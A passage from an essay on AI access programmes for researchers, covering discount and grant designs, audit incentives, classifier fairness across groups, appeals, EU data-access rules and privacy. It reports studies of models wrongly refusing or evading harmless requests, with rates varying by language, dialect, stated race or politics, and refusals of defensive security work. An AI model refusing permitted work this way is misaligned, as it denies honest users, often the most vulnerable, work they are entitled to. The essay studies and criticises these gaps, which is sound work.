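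| Verified accounts with sampled audits | Identity first, then some of the work | Mix commercial work into a research account | Researchers without an institution to vouch for them |
| Capped credits | Whether the person belongs to an eligible group | Open several accounts | Projects that need more than the cap |
| Refunds after publication | The published result | Attach unrelated bills to a paper | People who can't pay first, or whose results are too dangerous to publish |
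| Classifier used only to find cases for review | The cases that the classifier picks out | Disguise the unrelated work | Depends on how users get the discount in the first place |

A provider awarding a grant can judge the whole project. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. One suggested experiment trains a model in defensive cybersecurity skills, then measures how much it has improved at both defence and attack. Someone who reads the proposal can see why the researchers need both measurements, but a classifier given only the attack tests might mistake the researchers for criminals.

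The main disadvantage of grants is how much work it takes to apply. *What research commons can learn from UBI* cites a 2018 survey in which lead researchers spent 16% of their time preparing proposals and another 6.3% on administration before an award. For very large projects, applying seems worth the effort. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes grants that an organization would earn in stages, with a duty to publish the relevant details.

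*What research commons can learn from UBI* recommends giving a defined research community free computing power, data and models for small projects, without reviewing proposals. A commenter objected that almost all of it would go to projects the funder would not approve of. The reply conceded that a limit per person could prevent dangerous uses but would not reserve the resources for safety research, and added a second restriction, on the type of access.

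A cap at least limits the cost of a mistake. AI Futures Project reasons similarly in suggesting that the required share for safety start at 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively spent it all on capability research. A provider could likewise give every eligible researcher $500 and decide in advance how much leakage it could afford. This would suit the student's first trial runs better than a three-month wait.

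A cap per person gives people a reason to pretend to be several people, and so do some schemes for matching funds. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* recommends quadratic financing, in which the government tops up a project according to how many developers contribute:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers give $100 each, the project gets (10 + 10 + 10 + 10)², or $1,600, so the government adds $1,200. If one developer gives $400, the government adds nothing. A developer with $400 could therefore gain the project $1,200 by posing as four contributors. The proposal needs defences against fake contributors and collusion, but it doesn't need a classifier to judge which requests are research.

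Verified accounts deal with this problem more directly. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that AI companies should give certain outputs only to verified users, and a provider could restrict a discount in the same way. Verification would not stop a researcher from running a friend's business through her discounted account, so the provider would also need audits.

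Audits deter cheating only if getting caught is expensive. Suppose a researcher can save $1,000 by cheating, the provider audits 10% of accounts, and auditors recognize 80% of the cheating they examine. A cheat then has an 8% chance of getting caught. If she only has to repay the $1,000, she still gains $920 on average. To remove that gain, getting caught would have to cost her another $11,500:

$1,000 × 92% / 8% = $11,500

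A professor may value her reputation at more than that. Someone with an anonymous account has no reputation to lose, so audits work much better after an identity check.

The provider could refund half of a project's bill after the researchers published their methods, results and code. The decision could then be based on what came of the work, which is evidence a classifier never has. Someone could still use AI to write a thin paper and claim a large commercial bill as its cost, so the provider would need a limit per project and a reviewer who could judge whether the experiments explained the bill. It would also have to give refunds for negative results, or researchers would have a reason to exaggerate. The student would still have to pay the full $6,600 up front.

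A classifier could still help auditors choose which requests to check. Suppose verified researchers send 10,000 discounted requests, 8,000 of which are safety research. An auditor who picks requests at random will find other work 20% of the time. With the recall of 90% and the false positive rate of 2% from before, the classifier will reject 1,960 of the 2,000 other requests, along with 800 that are safety research. An auditor who picks only from these 2,760 rejected requests will find other work 71% of the time.

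The real figure would probably be lower, because a safety researcher's other work is often machine learning too, and disguises would lower it further. If the researchers disguised all 2,000 of the other requests and 80% passed as safety research, the auditor would never see 1,600 of them, and only 33% of the cases left for her to check would be other work. That is still better than choosing cases at random, and the classifier's label isn't the final decision. The auditor can ask the student why her account is reading so much office email, and the student can show her the experiment.

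## Who bears the errors, and what would make them fair

An auditor can ask the student why her account reads so much office email, but a classifier that wrongly blocks her request or withholds her discount gives her no chance to explain. It may also make these mistakes more often with some groups of users than with others. Whether its use is fair depends on who bears the errors and what they can do about them.

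### Three tests that can conflict

Suppose a provider compares two groups of users, such as the speakers of two languages. It could ask for any of these:

- Equal false positive rates: a harmless request is equally likely to get flagged in either group.
- Equal recall: a harmful request is equally likely to get flagged in either group.
- Equal precision: a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, so it means the same for everyone.

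Suppose Groups A and B each send 10,000 requests, and the classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate for both. The only difference is that 1% of Group A's requests are harmful, compared with 10% of Group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 495 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 67% |

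If every request came from a different person and the provider suspended everyone it flagged, 85% of the people it suspended in Group A would be innocent, compared with 33% in Group B.

The provider can't tune this difference away. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the quantities are tied together:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

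If precision and recall are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ. To raise Group A's precision to 67% at the same recall, the provider would have to cut that group's false positive rate to about 0.45%. The classifier would then be 11 times as likely to flag a harmless request from Group B as one from Group A. Lowering Group B's precision to 15% instead would be worse, since the classifier would have to flag 55% of that group's harmless requests.

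Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both were right, because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

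Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. Their versions of the three tests can all hold only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so a provider can't avoid the conflict by replacing its classifier with human reviewers.

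Which test matters most depends on what the label does. When it blocks requests, equal false positive rates seem the best protection for honest users. The system administrator shouldn't be stopped more often just because more criminals share her language. When the label grants a discount, recall is the share of eligible requests that get the lower price. If a half-price discount has a recall of 90% for professors and 60% for independent researchers, professors pay an average of 55 cents for research with a list price of $1, and independent researchers pay 70 cents.

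Equal error rates are not enough for either purpose. A provider could equalize its false positive rates without helping anyone, by blocking more harmless requests from the group it currently treats better.

### Classifier errors by language and dialect

Some of the largest measured differences are between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open classifier that screens requests to language models. On its developers' own multilingual test, the smaller version flagged 22% of harmless English prompts, but 69% of those in Indic languages (the group that includes Hindi) and 63% of those in Southeast Asian languages. A version five times as large still flagged 61% and 53%. (The paper also compares these rates with 4.3% for English, but that figure comes from different tests.)

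The developers blame limited training data. Harmful examples made up a smaller share of the data in these languages, partly because the translating model refused to translate some of them. This can't be the whole explanation, since a shortage of harmful examples would more likely make a classifier miss harmful content than flag harmless content.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found missed harm when they tested five open systems in 11 languages. The systems included Qwen3Guard, another classifier for requests to language models. The tests used harmless statements that resemble hate speech and hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults.

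| Classifier | Language | Harmless text flagged | Harmful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, smaller version | English | 22% | 0.3% |
| | Indic languages | 69% | 6% |
| | Southeast Asian languages | 63% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | English | 26% | 9% |
| | Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% |

Qwen3Guard can hardly tell harmful from harmless statements in Hindi. It ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one 54% of the time, compared with 84% in English and 50% for a coin toss. Its false positive rate is lower in Hindi than in English because it flags few Hindi statements of any kind, so comparing false positives alone would wrongly suggest that it treats Hindi speakers better.

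The tests were deliberately difficult, and they covered hate speech, which Qwen3Guard was not built to detect. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells online safety tools. Still, uneven performance across languages hurts honest users more than dishonest ones. A criminal can translate a request into the language the filter classifies least accurately, but an administrator who writes only Hindi can't switch languages to avoid its errors.

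Error rates can also differ between dialects of one language. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares a toxicity classifier's scores for posts in African American English and standard American English. The false positive rate was higher for African American English at nearly every threshold, so changing the threshold would not have removed the gap.

Some gaps in error rates between groups come partly from the choice of test sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly labelled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. When the researchers compared matching sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and the test included such sentences for only some groups. The study covers the people mentioned in a text rather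 than its writers, but comparisons between users can go wrong in the same way. If Indian customers send more security questions than French ones, a classifier will flag them more often even if it treats identical requests the same way.

### Refusals that depend on who seems to be asking

A model can also refuse without any separate classifier, and several studies have varied the information it gets about the user. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, along with a control set. Averaged over the models, refusal rates in eight languages differed by at most 5 percentage points. Individual models showed larger differences, but these partly cancelled out in the averages because the models tended to refuse more in different languages. Someone who uses only one model can therefore face a larger gap than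 the averages show. Nationality mattered less, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 points depending on whether the user or the person affected came from the American or the Chinese side.

English speakers sometimes face more wrongful refusals than speakers of other languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language.

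Stated identity had a clearer effect in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), which tested Gemma 3 12B on completing sentences from Wikipedia. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user introduced himself as Black than when he introduced himself as white. Nearly all the responses counted as refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Another model, Qwen 3, never refused.

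Haq and Saldías also conclude that users can avoid refusals by writing in a dialect instead of stating their identity. But their counts for Black users suggest that leaving out the biography helped more than the dialect did. Out of about 2,200 requests in each version, Gemma evaded 630 when the biography said the user was Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English without any biography.

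A user's apparent political views can also affect refusals. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the time when users' biographies suggested conservative views, against a comparison rate of 3.1% on the same questions.

How often models refuse professionals' requests depends on the task. In Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders, models refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system and 34.3% of those about malware, but none about reading logs. Mentioning authorization made refusals more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect when users of small, locally run models invoked legal authority.

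An older study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), found a large gap by education when it put short user biographies before exam questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a non-native English speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

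Most of these biographies were invented, and few people begin a question by stating their race. None of the studies measured the classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable or GPT-6. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic compares how often its cybersecurity classifiers block different kinds of work, but not how often they block users of different languages. An administrator in Mumbai therefore has reason to wonder whether Fable blocks her more often than it blocks a colleague in London, but she has no published figure to check.

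### What someone can do about a mistake

Even a classifier with equal error rates will be wrong about some people. A fair procedure would give them six things:

- Published criteria, so that they can tell in advance what the provider allows.
- Notice that a classifier has affected their answer, account or price.
- Reasons specific enough to respond to.
- Correction of the mistake, including a refund where it cost them money.
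- An appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.
- Outside audits, which can find patterns that no single user can see.

The two providers with the most elaborate checks offer some of this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Detailed tiers for cybersecurity; examples for building language models | Tiers for Daybreak, with "too ambiguous" requests left to judgement |
| Notice | Message when a weaker model answers | Message about a safety check; warning email before an organization loses access |
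| Reasons | Category of the block | General explanation; none for at least one failed identity check |
| Correction | Feedback; new application after seven days | New application, even for members removed through OpenAI's own error |
| Appeal | For disabled accounts; apparently none for a single blocked request | For suspended accounts; some blocks on individual users can't currently be lifted |
| Outside audit of wrongly blocked users | None published | None published |

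Notice is in fairly good shape, especially since Anthropic stopped hiding its limits on building language models.

The reasons given for a block are harder to improve, because telling users which phrase triggered it would also help attackers. A provider could instead tell the administrator what evidence would change the decision, such as proof that she is responsible for the server. That would help an honest user more than a dishonest one, who would have to forge the proof.

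An appeal also does little without new evidence. Two careful readers often disagree about the same conversation, so a second reading may only replace one guess with another. A reviewer who can see a tester's contract with her client, for example, has evidence that the classifier lacked.

Nobody could review every block this way. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 10,098 of a million requests. If users appealed 5% of those decisions and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 84 hours, and large providers handle far more than a million requests. It would make more sense to reserve appeals for lost accounts, rejected applications and repeated blocks of the same user, which are also the mistakes that harm people most.

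Outside testers currently look for attacks that safeguards fail to stop. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic had Trajectory Labs spend about 74 hours trying to get past its cybersecurity safeguards with over 6,500 requests. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and described the refusals as "consistently restrictive". These results are encouraging about stopping attackers, but neither test measured how many defenders the safeguards block by mistake.

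Such an audit would have to be large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier is wrong 10% of the time in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language will still show, by chance, an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst. Reliably detecting one language with an error rate of 20% takes about 200 cases per language. When errors are rare, an auditor would need far more cases, roughly 23,500 harmless requests per language to detect that the false positive rate is 0.2% in one language and 0.1% in another.

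Only the provider has that much real traffic. Anthropic has already had a language model grade samples of its cybersecurity traffic, in at least one case with a method that combines the results to protect users' privacy. It could publish block rates by language in the same way and let an outside auditor check the method.

### Rules about institutions, countries and documents

Access programmes also make errors, some of which follow directly from their rules. Suppose 700 of 1,000 genuine researchers work at universities and 300 work independently. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second can meet the requirements, the programme reaches 69% of the people it is for. It falls far short of equal recall between the two groups, even if the overall figure looks acceptable.

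There are security reasons for such rules. A university can confirm that a researcher exists, supervise her work and discipline her if she misuses her access. A government may be able to force a laboratory to hand over its account, however honest the staff are. An official document is harder to fake than a job title on a website.

Each rule also excludes people, such as independent researchers or residents of certain countries, for reasons unrelated to what they would do with the model. Requiring the name on a certificate to match the applicant's may cause trouble for someone who married and changed her name after earning it, or whose name has several spellings in Latin script.

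These reasons are much stronger for restricting dangerous capabilities than for restricting a discount. If a provider lets someone write exploits for power grids, it matters a lot which government could seize her account. If the provider already sells her the ordinary model at full price, a discount lets her use it more but gives her no new capabilities. A provider that copied the rules of its cybersecurity programme into a research discount would exclude many of the same people with much less justification.

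The provider could accept weaker evidence for a discount and limit the amount at stake. An independent researcher might qualify with two published papers or a reference from an established researcher, and start with $500 in credits. References would favour people with connections, so they should not be the only way to qualify.

### When a public authority decides

In the European Union, a public authority already decides which researchers can see internal data that large technology companies would rather not share. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers studying risks such as the spread of illegal content can request this data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

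A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data, and promise to make her results available free of charge. The access must also be necessary for the project.

If a researcher meets the conditions, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. If the regulator later suspects that the researcher no longer qualifies, it has to let her respond before ending her access.

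The law stops a platform from rejecting an Article 40 application because it dislikes the research question. This addresses a problem with company programmes, which can turn away researchers who might embarrass the company. Applicants can also consult published criteria, unlike the companies the US government rejected when it selected customers for new models in June. However, the law does not give anyone cheaper tokens or fewer refusals from an AI model.

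Using the same procedure for AI research would have drawbacks. An independent researcher would still be excluded, because the law also requires an affiliation. Two rounds of review would be slow for a student whose chosen model may be out of date in ten weeks. A regulator might be generous with discounts that the provider has to pay for, and would probably know less than the provider about which exploits or virus experiments are dangerous.

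A regulator could perhaps decide only who counts as a genuine researcher and leave the provider to decide what each model may safely do. The student could then prove her status once instead of to each company.

### The cost in privacy

Better evidence about users usually requires collecting more information about them. Sabadin and colleagues propose judging a message by what it does instead of which words it contains, and they acknowledge that a system that needs the whole conversation exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis. Linking sessions and accounts to detect harmful requests that someone has split into parts has the same effect.

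Anthropic temporarily keeps all traffic with Fable 5, which affects every user, including those no classifier ever flags. Someone asking for recipes may not care, but a lawyer with a client's documents or a company with an unpatched flaw may have to use another model.

Identity checks affect fewer people but require more from each of them. Applicants may have to give the provider or its contractor a passport, a selfie and a description of their work. Thieves target such records. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said an attack on one of its contractors might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

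The danger is greatest for some of the people who most need access. A researcher who analyses the spyware her own government uses against journalists may legitimately want help with malware, but she also has good reason not to have her passport stored with a record of her requests.

A provider can reduce the risk by having a separate organization check the document, delete it and confirm only that the person qualifies. A university or professional body could similarly vouch for a member without naming her. The provider would then find it harder to notice one person using several accounts, unless the organization limited each person to one confirmation. Accepting some loss of control seems reasonable for a discount, but much less so for access to a model that writes exploits.

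Checking for unequal treatment also raises a privacy problem. A provider can't compare its error rates for Black and white users without asking about race or guessing it, and many users would object to both. Language is easier to check because it is visible in the request. For other traits, an outside auditor could recruit volunteers to send the same harmless requests from their own accounts and share the responses.
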